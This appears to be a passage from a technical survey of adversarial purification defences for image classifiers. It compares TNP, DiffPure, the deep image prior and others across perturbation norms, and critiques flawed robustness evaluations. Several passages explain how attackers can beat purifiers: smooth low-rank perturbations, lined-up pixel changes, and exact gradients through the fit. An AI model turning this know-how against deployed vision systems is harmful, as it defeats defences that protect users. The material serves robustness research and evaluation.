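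Compression, like low-rank fitting, involves a trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving the subject. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed face photographs to 1,024 bytes and tested perturbations made without access to the face-recognition system. JPEG 2000, a successor to JPEG, removed the perturbations best but did the most damage to the person's identity. Their own trained codec was among the best at preserving identity but removed the least of the perturbations.

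### The deep image prior

*Deep Image Prior* (2017) replaces the hand-written penalty with the structure of a neural network. It uses gradient descent to fit an untrained network f, with weights θ and a fixed array of random numbers u as input, to the image x:

minimize ‖f_θ(u) − x‖² over θ

The order in which the network learns separates the image from the perturbation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it learns broad shapes and repeated structure quickly and irregular detail slowly. The objective does not separate them, because the network has enough weights to copy x exactly, including any perturbation.

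A simplified calculation shows the effect of stopping early. Suppose each step removes 1% of the remaining error in a smooth pattern but only 0.01% in a noise-like one. After 500 steps, the output contains 99% of the smooth pattern and 5% of the noise-like one. After 20,000 steps, it also contains 86% of the noise-like pattern.

The stopping time therefore plays the same role as the rank in truncated SVD. Stopping at step 500 assumes that the network learns everything the classifier needs before then, and most of the perturbation afterwards. This assumption is harder to examine than a rank limit because no formula defines which patterns the network learns quickly.

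DIPDefend, which Dai, Feng and colleagues published in 2020, applied this idea to adversarial examples. It chooses when to stop fitting each image, aiming for a point after the network has learned features that resist small changes but before it has learned the fragile ones. *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022) likewise found that the network reproduces low frequencies first and that prolonged fitting restores the perturbation.

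*Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021) runs the whole sequence of reconstructions through the classifier, instead of stopping at a fixed time, and finds where the predicted class changes. It then interpolates to images on the boundary between the two classes and denoises them to produce its output. The output therefore depends on the classifier's predictions, which an attacker can try to manipulate.

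Choosing when to stop is difficult even for ordinary noise. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) shows that nearly optimal stopping is possible with two copies of an image with independent noise. The network fits one copy, and the other is used to detect when it has started to learn noise. A purifier receives only one attacked image, and duplicating it would duplicate the perturbation. The paper's practical method needs no second copy or accurate estimate of the noise level, but it was developed for image restoration, where the noise is not designed to look like part of the picture.

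### Untrained networks compared with TNP

Lin and colleagues compared TNP with a deep image prior and a masked autoencoder on CIFAR-10, using an ordinary classifier and AutoAttack with an l∞ limit of 8/255. As in their other tests, they may have run the attack without taking the purifier into account. The last two columns give typical pixel errors calculated from the published PSNR values.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean image to its reconstruction | Attacked image to its reconstruction |
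|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 90.43% | 38.28% | 6.3/255 | 6.0/255 |
| Masked autoencoder | 88.28% | 1.56% | 11.5/255 | 12.4/255 |
| TNP | 82.23% | 55.27% | 9.0/255 | 10.4/255 |

TNP's 17-point lead over the deep image prior is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 512 images. But the deep image prior reproduced attacked images as closely as clean ones, which suggests it ran long enough to learn much of the perturbation. Stopping it earlier would probably have lowered its standard accuracy and raised its robust accuracy. Lin and colleagues do not report when they stopped it, so the comparison does not show which method is better at the same standard accuracy.

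The masked autoencoder changed clean images more than TNP did, but almost every attack still succeeded. To work, a purifier therefore has to remove the particular detail that carries the perturbation.

### Perturbations that are cheap to represent

All these methods remove what they find costly to represent, as low-rank fitting does. They differ in which patterns are costly. For a perturbation of 8/255 on a plain background, the likely results are:

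| Perturbation | Truncated SVD | Total variation | JPEG, quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random static | Partly removed | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| Alternating light and dark rows | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| One large, slightly lighter rectangle | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept |

The rectangle has rank 1, a short outline and almost no fine detail. A deep image prior would probably keep it too, because its network learns broad shapes first. An attacker who suspects that a model-free purifier is in use, but doesn't know which one, could therefore make large, smooth changes. Running several of these purifiers in a row would not reliably remove such changes.

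Smooth perturbations still have to fool the classifier. They have done this well on ImageNet, but Sharma and colleagues found no such advantage on CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers are more sensitive to fine detail. The purifiers' shared weakness is therefore likely to matter more for large photographs than for the small images used to test most of them.

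## Robustness across norms and kinds of perturbation

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far are for l∞ attacks. An attacker could also work within an l2 limit, change a few pixels by any amount, or blur or warp the image. Adversarial training against one kind of attack often fails against another. Purifiers may do better because they don't have to be fitted to a particular attack, but the evidence for TNP covers only two norms.

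### How each norm spreads a change

An l∞ limit gives every pixel value its own allowance, and attacks usually use most of it everywhere. An l2 limit is a single budget for the whole image, which the attacker can spread thinly or spend on a few values. For a CIFAR image of 3,072 values, the common limits work out as follows:

| Limit | Change per value if spread evenly | Values it can change by 8/255 | Values it can change by 0.5 |
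|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 3,072 | 0 |
| l2, 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 1,016 | 4 |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 254 | 1 |
| l1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 382 | 24 |

A full-strength l∞ perturbation has an l2 size of 1.74, which gives it three times the energy of an l2 perturbation of size 1.0 and twelve times the energy of one of size 0.5. An l2 attack makes up for its lower energy by concentrating it where the classifier is most sensitive.

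A linear unit with weights w shows the difference. The worst l∞ perturbation follows only the signs of the weights, the worst l2 perturbation is proportional to w itself, and the worst l1 perturbation changes only the value with the largest weight. If pixel values had no upper or lower bound, the unit's sum would shift by

- l∞: ε · Σ|wᵢ|
- l2: ε · √(Σwᵢ²)
- l1: ε · max|wᵢ|

Suppose one classifier gives a weight of 1 to ten values, and another gives a weight of 0.01 to 1,000 values. The weights add up to 10 in both, so an l∞ attack of 8/255 shifts either classifier's output by 0.31. An l2 attack of size 1.0 shifts the first output by 3.2 and the second by 0.32. Training against l∞ attacks penalises only the total weight, so it does not favour the second classifier, even though that one is ten times harder to attack under l2.

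### Adversarial training under another norm

Deep networks are not linear, but they show a similar pattern. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time. They then attacked it with full knowledge of the network, using the limits in the table above and 0.5 for l2:

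| Trained against | Standard accuracy | l∞ | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| l∞ and l1 | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

The last column counts an image only if it is classified correctly under every attack. The l∞ network fails almost completely under l1 attacks, but under l2 attacks it scores only nine points below the network trained for l2.

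That small loss depends on the l2 limit. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used a limit of 1.0, at which an l∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 19.2% and an l2-trained one scored 47.8%. In Croce and Hein's tests, a different l∞-trained ResNet-50 with similar l∞ robustness scored 59.4% at a limit of 0.5. So l∞ training protects against small l2 perturbations, but the protection weakens quickly as the limit grows.

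Training on several norms improves robustness to them together, but can reduce robustness to each one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, gaining robustness to one type of perturbation means losing robustness to another. In their experiments, networks trained on several attacks did not match networks trained on each attack alone. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against l∞, l2 and l1 attacks together from 40.6% to 47.0%. Croce and Hein later reached 51.2% by briefly retraining a much larger network that had been trained against l∞ attacks, but its accuracy against those attacks fell by 11 points.

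Their method trains only on l∞ and l1 perturbations, and geometry explains why this also gives l2 robustness with almost no extra work. A perturbation that just exceeds both limits can have an l2 size as small as 0.22, so in general, robustness in the two norms guarantees l2 robustness only up to that size. But a linear classifier that withstands two perturbations also withstands any weighted average of them. This raises the guaranteed l2 size to about √(12 × 8/255), or 0.6, which covers the 0.5 limit but not 1.0.

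However, no list of training attacks is complete. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a classifier on a spatial attack, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The classifier scored 53.9% under that attack but 0.1% under l∞ attacks and 0.2% under l2 attacks. They argue that equally visible perturbations of different kinds lie at very different l∞ and l2 distances from the original image, so a limit large enough to include them all would be too large to train on.

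Their alternative limits perturbations by how much they change a network's internal features, a distance that tracks human judgement better. A network trained this way reached 30.2% accuracy under l∞, 34.9% under l2 and 46.4% under the spatial attack, though it had trained on none of the three. It was less accurate under l∞ than a network trained against l∞, and their own strongest feature-based attack reduced its accuracy to 2.1%.

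### Why a purifier might carry over

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* gives the standard argument for purifiers: the purification model is trained independently of any threat model or classifier, so it can defend against attacks nobody anticipated. A low-rank purifier has no training at all, which makes the argument look even stronger. But the conclusion needs three premises:

1. The purifier's settings do not depend on the attack.
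2. Perturbations of every kind lack the structure that the purifier preserves.
3. Whatever survives purification is too weak to fool the classifier, at the strength each threat model allows.

Never having seen an attack supports only the first premise. A purifier that returned every image unchanged would satisfy it too.

In practice, purification is only partly independent of the attack, because the best settings can depend on the type of perturbation. DiffPure worked best with a noise time step of 0.15 against a spatial attack, compared with 0.075 to 0.1 against l∞ and l2 attacks. Its published comparison across threats uses 0.125 as a compromise. The tensor purifier of Bhattarai and colleagues needed separate tuning for each norm.

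A purifier can also work well under one norm and badly under another. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, compared several ways of damaging an image before a generative network repairs it. One version added noise and used a single random mask, and another used four masks in turn so that the network regenerated every pixel. Before any adversarial training, both scored about 71% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255. Under l2 with a limit of 1.0, the single-mask version scored 63.1% and the four-mask version 26.2%. The l2 attack averaged gradients over the random choices, which the l∞ attack may not have done, but both versions faced the same two attacks.

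### TNP under l2 attacks

The authors of TNP tested it under both norms in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack:

| Defence | Standard accuracy | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, l∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 43.65% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 70.45% |
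| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| TNP | 88.3% | 73.2% | 67.0% | 70.1% |

Lin and colleagues claim that TNP beats adversarial training by 26.45 points, the difference between TNP's average of 70.1% and the l2-trained classifier's 43.65%. Both adversarial training rows come from Laidlaw and colleagues' 2020 work. Newer classifiers, which are larger and trained with synthetic images, exceed 70% under l∞ alone, so much of the gain comes from comparing TNP with an old baseline.

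TNP has the best l∞ score in the table, but under l2 it trails DiffPure by 3.9 points and AToP by 6.4. Its average is also slightly below DiffPure's. AToP has the highest average, but it uses a generative adversarial network rather than a diffusion model, and that network was fine-tuned on FGSM attacks. The attackers' knowledge may also differ, since DiffPure's scores come from attacks through the whole purifier and TNP's may not.

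The l2 perturbations have only a third of the energy of the l∞ ones, yet TNP did worse against them. One possible reason, though nobody has tested it, is that an l∞ attack has to flatten its perturbation to ±ε. For example, a smooth diagonal wave that repeats every 32 pixels has rank 2. Flattening it to two values turns it into sharp diagonal stripes of rank 16, with about 19% of the energy outside the two strongest patterns. A low-rank fit can remove that 19%, but an l2 attacker can use the smooth wave, which the fit would leave intact.

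TNP scored 73.2% with the ResNet-50 but only 55.27% with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The other purifiers showed no such drop. DiffPure scored 70.0% and 70.64% with the same two designs, and AToP scored 71.2% and 72.85%. More fragile perturbations may not fully explain the difference, because TNP also lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by only 6.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the WideResNet. The ResNet-50 may tolerate TNP's reconstructions better, or the settings may have differed.

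Lin and colleagues also report results with a WideResNet-28-10 at the smaller l2 limit of 0.5. TNP scored 68.16% with an ordinary classifier, about ten points below DiffPure's 78.58%. With an adversarially trained classifier, TNP scored 79.49%, less than a point above DiffPure's score with an ordinary classifier.

The comparison omits the robust classifier's own l2 score, so it is unclear how much of the 79.49% is due to TNP. Croce and Hein tested another l∞-trained WideResNet-28-10 without a purifier, and it scored 67.2% at this limit. If the two classifiers are similar, TNP adds about 12 points under l2.

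### Attacks that change only a few pixels

An l0 attack limits how many pixels change but not by how much. Adversarial training against l∞ gives little protection from such attacks. A WideResNet that Croce and Hein trained against l∞ scored 7.3% under an l0 attack, compared with 40.9% for one trained against l1. Lin and colleagues did not test TNP against l0 or l1 attacks, so we can only infer its likely behaviour from its objective.

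Squared error weights large changes heavily. Leaving one pixel wrong by 0.5 adds as much to the objective as leaving 254 pixels wrong by 8/255. With an absolute-value penalty, the same error adds only as much as 16 such pixels. Least squares therefore favors reproducing an altered pixel much more strongly, even if this makes the rest of the image slightly less accurate.

The rank limit partly counters this. In one colour channel, an isolated pixel changed by 0.5 is a rank-1 pattern with a singular value of 0.5. If the weakest pattern that truncation keeps has a singular value of 0.7, the isolated pixel usually can't displace it, and most of the change disappears. But five pixels in the same row, each changed by 0.5, form a single pattern with a singular value of 0.5 × √5, or about 1.1, which is enough to displace it. An attacker who expects truncation would therefore do better to line the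 pixels up. A 3-by-3 median filter would remove either arrangement from a plain background, because at most three of the nine values in any window are wrong.

The absolute-value penalty in robust PCA suits attacks on isolated pixels better than l∞ attacks. A purifier that has to handle both could use the Huber loss, which squares small errors and grows only linearly for large ones. This would reduce the influence of isolated pixels without changing how the fit treats small errors. It would not remove a small, dense perturbation that already fits the low-rank structure.

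TNP's special loss seems poorly matched to sparse attacks, because its allowance of 0.1 per pixel covers only a fifth of a 0.5 change. Pooling doesn't help much, because one round on an enlarged CIFAR image mixes few of the original pixels.

Dropping pixels at random is also unreliable. If an attacker changes ten pixels and a mask drops each pixel with probability one half, only one mask in 1,024 will remove all ten on average. The completion step then treats any changed pixels that remain as correct.

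### Blur, patches and distortion

Some attacks are not naturally described as adding anything. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, studied three of them:

- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of its neighbours. The attacker chooses the weights.
- A patch covers part of the image with a pattern of the attacker's choice.
- A flow field moves each pixel's content a short distance, which bends shapes.

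An altered image can always be written as the original plus a difference, but the difference may be enormous. Shifting a picture of alternating black and white rows by one row changes every value by 1, which gives the difference an l2 norm of 55, though a person would barely notice. Nan and colleagues argue that a purifier built for additive noise can't undo such a change if it permits only small corrections, and that if it permits large ones, it may turn the picture into something else, because images from several classes become possible answers.

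They tested two purifiers of this type, DiffPure and LM (likelihood maximization), which adjusts the image until a diffusion model rates it as more probable. NAPPure, their own method, also uses a diffusion model. The attack was a version of PGD with white-box access, generated separately for each defence. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was:

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Flow field | Additive, l∞ 8/255 |
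|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57% | 10.74% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training on the same type | 20.11% | 76.37% | 14.25% | 35.35% |
| DiffPure | 59.38% | 69.73% | 23.06% | 79.10% |
| LM | 60.16% | 36.13% | 13.09% | 70.12% |
| NAPPure, told the type | 66.40% | 76.75% | 48.24% | 82.81% |
| NAPPure, not told the type | 60.54% | 76.37% | 25.39% | 76.56% |

The absolute levels are probably too high, since DiffPure's 79.10% in the last column exceeds both the 70.64% in its original evaluation and the 46.88% in a later one. The differences between columns are more informative. DiffPure kept most of its robustness against patches but lost more than half of it against flow fields.

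On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, additive purifiers sometimes left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Under the blur attack, accuracy was 57.42% with no defence and 53.32% with LM. Under the patch attack, it was 13.67% with or without LM.

The strength of the distortion matters too. DiffPure scored 55.0% under the spatial attack in its original evaluation, more than twice its flow-field score here. That attack makes subtle distortions, while the flow field could move content by up to three pixels in an image 32 pixels wide.

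NAPPure looks for a clean image x and attack parameters ε that together explain the received image:

minimize ‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(ε) + λ₂ · ‖x_adv − f(x, ε)‖²

D is the diffusion model's denoiser, so the first term is small when x looks like a natural image. The function f applies the suspected change, such as blur, and φ penalises extreme parameters. The last term requires the clean image, once changed by f, to match the received image.

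The main version of NAPPure requires the type of change to be specified in advance, though not its parameters. The version that covers all four types together scored 25.39% against flow fields on CIFAR-10, only about two points above DiffPure. Specifying the type also didn't always help much. Against blur on ImageNet, NAPPure scored 21.48% and DiffPure 20.83%.

Attackers can also combine changes. When Nan and colleagues applied weaker versions of all four to each traffic sign, DiffPure scored 30.00%, and the version of NAPPure built for combinations scored 54.49%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier achieves more than trivial accuracy against an attacker who combines spatial and l∞ changes.

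### What low-rank fitting could undo

No one appears to have tested TNP or truncated SVD against these attacks, but the effect of each change on rank gives some indication.

Low-rank fitting cannot reverse blur. An evenly weighted blur mixes neighbouring rows and then neighbouring columns, and neither step can raise a matrix's rank. This makes the blurred image at least as easy to fit as the sharp one, so the purifier will reproduce the blur and perhaps add more.

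A patch usually survives too, because it is strong and compact. A 7-by-7 patch that changes each pixel by 0.5 in the same direction has rank 1 and a singular value of 3.5, far above those of most of an image's weaker patterns. If the patch's location were known, the purifier could delete that area and fill it in with matrix completion. Let A be the part of the image that shares no rows or columns with the patch, B the rest of the patch's columns, and C the rest of its rows. If A has the same rank as the complete clean image, the missing block is exactly C · A⁺ · B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. This can continue a wall or a stripe behind the patch, but it can't recover a face or a number that appears only there.

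A low-rank fit often cannot remove geometric distortion. Reordering an image's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values, so truncation leaves a shift that wraps around the edges in place. Bending a straight vertical edge does raise the rank, but truncation tends to blur the bent edge instead of moving it back. Recolouring is just as difficult to remove. Making the whole red channel 10% darker leaves its rank unchanged, and the DiffPure paper also lists colour changes as a weakness of its method.

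In principle, NAPPure could use a low-rank penalty instead of a diffusion model. This might work for patches if the search could locate them. For blur, the penalty would wrongly favour treating the blurred image as clean, because that image would often have a lower rank than the sharp original.

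## Robustness across attack algorithms and against attackers who know the defence

A purifier can withstand one attack but fail against another that searches better for adversarial perturbations or takes the purifier into account. Testing several algorithms that all ignore the purifier shows only whether better searching defeats it, so high scores are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has a copy of the purifier.

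### TNP under AutoAttack and PGD

Lin and colleagues compared TNP with adversarially trained classifiers and generative purifiers on CIFAR-10, using two attack algorithms, AutoAttack and PGD with EOT, and an l∞ limit of 8/255. They took their PGD settings, 200 steps with 20 samples each, from Lee and Kim's 2023 guidelines for testing diffusion purifiers. They report that TNP ranked first when each defence was judged by its lower score under the two attacks, and that its average was 9.39 points above the best generative purifier's. They give the PGD scores only in a plot, without numbers.

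Purifiers' scores can differ widely between attacks, so testing them with a second attack algorithm matters. DiffPure's published score under AutoAttack is 70.64%, but Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report 51.25% under PGD with EOT for the same classifier design. Lin and colleagues found that scores varied less between the two attacks for adversarially trained classifiers than for generative purifiers.

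Average accuracy across attacks is not a useful measure of security, because an attacker will use whichever attack works. Even the lower of two attacks' accuracy scores can overstate security. If each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, an attacker who tries both on every image could leave anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many images both attacks fool.

TNP's lead over adversarially trained classifiers also seems to depend on pairing it with a robust classifier. With an ordinary WideResNet, TNP scores 55.27% under AutoAttack, too low to beat the adversarially trained classifiers. Its best score uses a robust classifier that Lin and colleagues do not list among the adversarially trained ones in this comparison, so much of the lead may come from that classifier.

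### The "no fixed parameters" argument

Lin and colleagues argue that TNP is harder to attack because it has no fixed model parameters. TNP computes a new set of tensor-train cores for every image, so an attacker has no fixed model to study in advance. The argument needs three premises:

1. An attacker needs fixed parameters in order to compute a useful perturbation.
2. An attacker can't work out how the new cores will depend on the image.
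3. The classifier behind the purifier does not give the attacker enough to work with.

All three are doubtful. An attacker needs to know how the output changes with the input, and a fixed procedure determines that whether or not it stores any parameters. Truncated SVD has no stored parameters either, yet anyone can calculate which perturbations it will keep. An attacker who has TNP's code can run it on any image and see the cores it produces. The classifier's weights also stay the same, so perturbations computed on the classifier alone may survive purification.

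TNP's fit is a long series of small adjustments, and an attacker can differentiate through each of them. Write x for the input image, y for the reconstruction, L for the loss and η for the step size. Plain gradient descent repeats

y_{t+1} = y_t − η · ∂L/∂y

Let J_t be the derivative of y_t with respect to x. By the chain rule,

J_{t+1} = (I − η · ∂²L/∂y²) · J_t − η · ∂²L/∂y∂x

For a single pixel with L = ½(y − x)², this becomes J_{t+1} = (1 − η) · J_t + η. If y starts from a random number and η is 0.1, J is 0.88 after 20 steps, so 88% of any change to the input pixel reaches the output, whatever the starting value. TNP's loss is more complicated, but the same rule applies. TNP's search for the allowance δ* uses the sign of a gradient, which has no useful derivative, so an attacker would have to hold δ* fixed or replace the sign with a smooth function.

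### A gradient that disappears by accident

An attack can easily omit both second derivatives in that formula by accident. By default, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, discards the information needed to differentiate a gradient again. With this default, the purifier still works normally, but the attack treats each adjustment as a constant, so J stays at its starting value.

If the fit starts from the attacked image, J stays at 1, which is the same as BPDA with the usual stand-in. If the fit starts from random numbers, J stays at 0 and the attack gets no gradient. TNP's cores start from random numbers, and the image affects them only through the loss, so an attack with this mistake would make the defence look much stronger than it is.

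Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, which purifies images by an optimisation based on CLIP. The original evaluation gave robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an l∞ limit of 8/255. When Wesego and Rooshenas included the missing second derivatives, both accuracies fell to 0.0%.

Räber and colleagues point out that a defence is not robust just because its gradients are difficult to compute. An attacker who can't differentiate through a purifier can still approximate it. For TNP, an attacker could train a neural network to imitate the purifier, or compute gradients through a shorter fit or a plain quantized tensor train.

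Attacks can also transfer from one purifier to another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested perturbations computed through one diffusion purifier on other purifiers, including simple filters, JPEG and several diffusion methods. The perturbations succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with an l∞ limit of only 4/255. All the purifiers used the same classifier, which makes transfer easier, and none was a tensor method. Attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers.

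### Nine defences re-tested

In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run extra computation on each incoming image. Some alter the image, others adapt the network, and seven use an additional network. All nine were less robust than originally reported. Five used a classifier that was already robust, but none improved its robustness and four reduced it.

These are five of the defences that alter the image, tested on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ limit of 8/255:

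| Defence | Additional network | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | No | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| HD | No | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| AID-purifier | Yes | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Self-supervised purification | Yes | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Score-based purification | Yes | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The first two are the most relevant to model-free purification. They use no generative model or outside images and leave the classifier unchanged. But unlike TNP, they use the classifier's gradients to decide how to alter the image.

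The anti-adversary method changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already predicted. This flattens the loss and misleads attacks that rely on gradients or confidence scores, but it doesn't change the predicted label. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that needs only that label. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy under RayS was exactly the same with the defence as without it.

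HD moves the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss summed over all classes. Its developers expected this to change wrong predictions more easily than correct ones. They mainly tested HD with perturbations computed on the classifier alone, and their adaptive attack ignored HD's random starting point. Croce and colleagues used BPDA, with four samples per gradient, to compute perturbations against a version of HD with 5 steps instead of 20, then tested them on the full version. Computing perturbations against a shortened version could also make an attack on TNP computationally feasible.

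Another of the nine defences corrects a network's internal features. In an argument similar to the one for TNP, its developers held that adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because the gradients of its optimisation were too difficult to compute. Croce and colleagues reproduced the original type of attack at a limit of 2/255 and measured 34.5% accuracy. When they attacked using an approximate gradient through the defence, accuracy fell to 5.6%.

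The best attack differed from one defence to another. For self-supervised purification, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final image. For score-based purification, they differentiated through the whole process and averaged over 200 samples. The score-based defence kept 33.7% accuracy under attack with a non-robust classifier, so processing the input helped, but less than half as much as the defence's developers had reported.

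### How transferred AutoAttack can inflate a score

Croce and colleagues also found a problem with running AutoAttack on a classifier and then testing a defended version on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it can't find a successful perturbation or if the classifier was already wrong. If the classifier is already robust, most of the "attacked" images are clean, and the defended version may classify them correctly because they contain no perturbation.

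A proper transfer also keeps the failed perturbations that raised the classifier's loss the most, since some of them may succeed once the defence has altered the image. This made a large difference for HD and for SODEF, which adds a layer based on differential equations to a robust classifier:

| Test | SODEF | HD |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Defence, with clean images in place of failed attacks | 60.9% | 69.2% |
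| Defence, with failed perturbations included | 52.2% | 65.9% |
| Defence, under the strongest attack in the re-test | 52.2% | 61.0% |

Both defences seemed to add six or seven points when the test included clean images. Under the strongest attack, both were slightly worse than the classifier alone.

TNP's rise from 67.73% to 72.85% with a robust classifier is similar in size, and the same problem could explain it. Out of 1,000 test images, AutoAttack would find no successful perturbation for about 680, and the classifier would get about 80 wrong before any attack. AutoAttack would return both groups unchanged and perturb the remaining 240 or so. If TNP kept the 680 correct, it would need to recover only about one in five of the 240 to reach 72.85%. Some of those perturbations may be easy to undo, because once AutoAttack finds a wrong answer, it doesn't work to increase the classifier's confidence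 in it.

This is only a possible explanation, and it can't account for TNP's results with ordinary classifiers. AutoAttack succeeds on every image that those classifiers get right, so very few clean images would remain in the test. For those results, the main concern is whether the attack took the purifier into account.

### Did the attacks on TNP include the purifier?

Lin and colleagues do not say whether their attacks passed through TNP, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

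The computing time required suggests that they did not. Purifying one CIFAR-10 image takes about 12.4 seconds. An attack with 200 steps and 20 samples per step needs 4,000 purifications. Without batching, that would take about 14 hours for one image and more than nine months for 512 images, plus the time to compute gradients. Processing many images together could be much faster, but the published timings are for single images and do not show by how much.

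The scores of simpler methods support the same conclusion. A plain tensor train with an ordinary classifier had 36.13% robust accuracy, whereas total variation minimization had almost none against BPDA at the same perturbation limit. A well-designed adaptive attack would probably have reduced the tensor train's accuracy to much less than 36%.

The use of EOT, however, suggests that the attack included something random, such as TNP. Averaging 20 gradients achieves nothing against a fixed classifier, because all 20 are identical. Even if the attack did pass through TNP, it could have lost the second derivatives, so we still wouldn't know how strong it was.

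The code would answer the question. Until it is available, TNP's figures are best read as robustness to attacks of unknown strength.

### Randomness gives limited protection

TNP also makes random choices, but these may not hinder an attacker much. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested five random defences that earlier researchers had broken using EOT. They repeated the attacks without EOT, usually with a smaller step size and often with more steps, and still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images.

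Ordinary PGD worked because many small steps, each with a new random choice, average out the randomness. Gao and colleagues showed this with a defence that rotates each ImageNet photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Fifty steps with one sample each worked as well as ten steps with five samples each, and both fooled the classifier every time. EOT becomes useful against more random defences, as it was against ME-Net.

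TNP may not be random enough for an attacker to need several purifications per step. PuTT, the method it builds on, reached the same reconstruction quality over a wide range of random starting values. If TNP also produces nearly the same image from different starting values, an attacker could use one purification per step and shorten the 200-step attack from 14 hours per image to about 40 minutes.

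Gao and colleagues also proved, in a simple setting, that a random defence protects less as the classifier learns to cope with it. Each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds a random number that averages 1, and retraining moves the classifier's threshold to compensate. If the random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

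| System | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defence, retrained, majority vote over many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defence helps until voting removes its effect. In this example, the defence never improves robust accuracy as usually defined, which is shown in the third column. It makes the surviving share look better mainly by causing errors on inputs that an attacker could have changed anyway.

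### Diffusion purifiers with corrected gradients

Recent tests of diffusion purifiers show how much faulty gradients can inflate robust accuracy. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found several faults in earlier attack code. Rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, and some code dropped second derivatives. With these faults corrected, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.11% to 48.05%, although the new attack took only ten steps. A related purifier's robust accuracy was 24.53% under an attack by Lee and Kim that used approximate gradients, and 19.53% with exact gradients.

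The way testers handle randomness matters just as much. Most earlier tests purified each attacked image once. Kassis and colleagues purified it ten times and scored the results in two ways. The strict score counts an image as correct only if all ten answers are right, which matters when an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image. The other score uses a majority vote. For DiffPure with a large WideResNet and an l∞ limit of 8/255, AutoAttack left:

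| Gradient | All ten answers right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |

With a majority vote, the defence appeared 33 points more robust under BPDA than under exact gradients. An evaluation of TNP that used only BPDA could be wrong by a similar amount.

MimicDiffusion is the closest parallel to TNP. It starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the result, so an attack that drops second derivatives gets no useful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradients and measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% when every purification had to be classified correctly.

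They also designed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits their visibility rather than their l∞ or l2 norm. Diffusion purifiers reached at most 3.13% accuracy against it, even with majority voting. Low-rank fits also tend to preserve smooth changes.

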